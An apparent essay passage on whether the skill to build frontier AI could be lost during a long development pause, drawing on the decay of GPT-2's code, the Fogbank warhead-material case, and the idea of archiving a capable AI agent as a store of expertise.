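AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI could be uninvented. It argues that people can copy and share technical knowledge about AI indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce materials. This is true of files and papers, but people can also copy the physics of the bomb indefinitely. The case for uninvention rests on the part of the skill that documents leave out.

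A common objection to pausing AI also assumes that little would be lost. On this view, chips and research ideas would accumulate during the pause, and progress would jump when work resumed. Teams could lose skills even as chips and ideas accumulated. If chips became much cheaper during the pause, a team that was out of practice could afford more mistakes, and Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 suggest that this can make up for a good deal of missing experience.

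There is no evidence from an actual halt in frontier training, but there is some about what happens to old code. GPT-2's code, which OpenAI published in 2019, was written for the first version of Google's TensorFlow library. It relies on a module that Google removed from the second version later that year, so it fails on any current installation of TensorFlow. An engineer can install the old library instead, but its official release also needs an old version of Python and does not support Nvidia's newer chips. People can still run GPT-2 today because other programmers converted the weights to a different format and wrote new software for them.

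Many other programs have had less attention, and the conference code that Wolter and Veeramacheneni checked often lacked the usual list of required software. Someone reviving such a program after twenty years would have to guess which versions of the software it used, and those may no longer be available. Laboratories can guard against this by storing each program with a complete copy of all the software it needs. They would also have to keep suitable chips or write a program that imitates them.

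Everything else about a long halt is inference. The engineers would move to other work, and after a few decades most would have retired. Hugging Face's account of training as learning by doing suggests that their judgement would fade, especially about problems that appear only on very large clusters. The Fogbank case, in which an agency had the recipe but still had to relearn the process, suggests that good records would not fully replace the engineers.

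The knowledge of how to build AI models would be harder to lose than the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a warhead material. New engineers could study training logs from successful and failed runs. If the original makers had saved copies of their models from each stage of training, the engineers could compare their own models with them at every stage. They could also train on the old models' answers and, unlike the Fogbank team, repeat small experiments cheaply.

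How much skill survived would therefore depend on the rules of the halt. If an agreement limited only the size of training runs, universities and companies could keep training small models, and much of the skill would survive through use. Engineers would mainly have to relearn how to manage very large runs. A ban on all AI research would stop teachers from passing their skills on to students, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined for bomb designers.

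A capable agent saved before the halt would be a store of skill that could itself do the work. Its skill would remain available after human engineers retired, and anyone could copy the agent. It could rewrite old programs for new chips and explain why a training script contained an odd setting. This is a strong reason to doubt that the skill would vanish. But the agent's judgement would still be limited to what it had learned before the halt, and present agents are much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing between research proposals.

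Someone would also have to get the agent running. If its serving program no longer worked on available machines, the agent couldn't repair it, because the agent would need that program to run. A caretaker could avoid this by keeping one working copy and moving it to new hardware every few years, while people who had done it before could still help.
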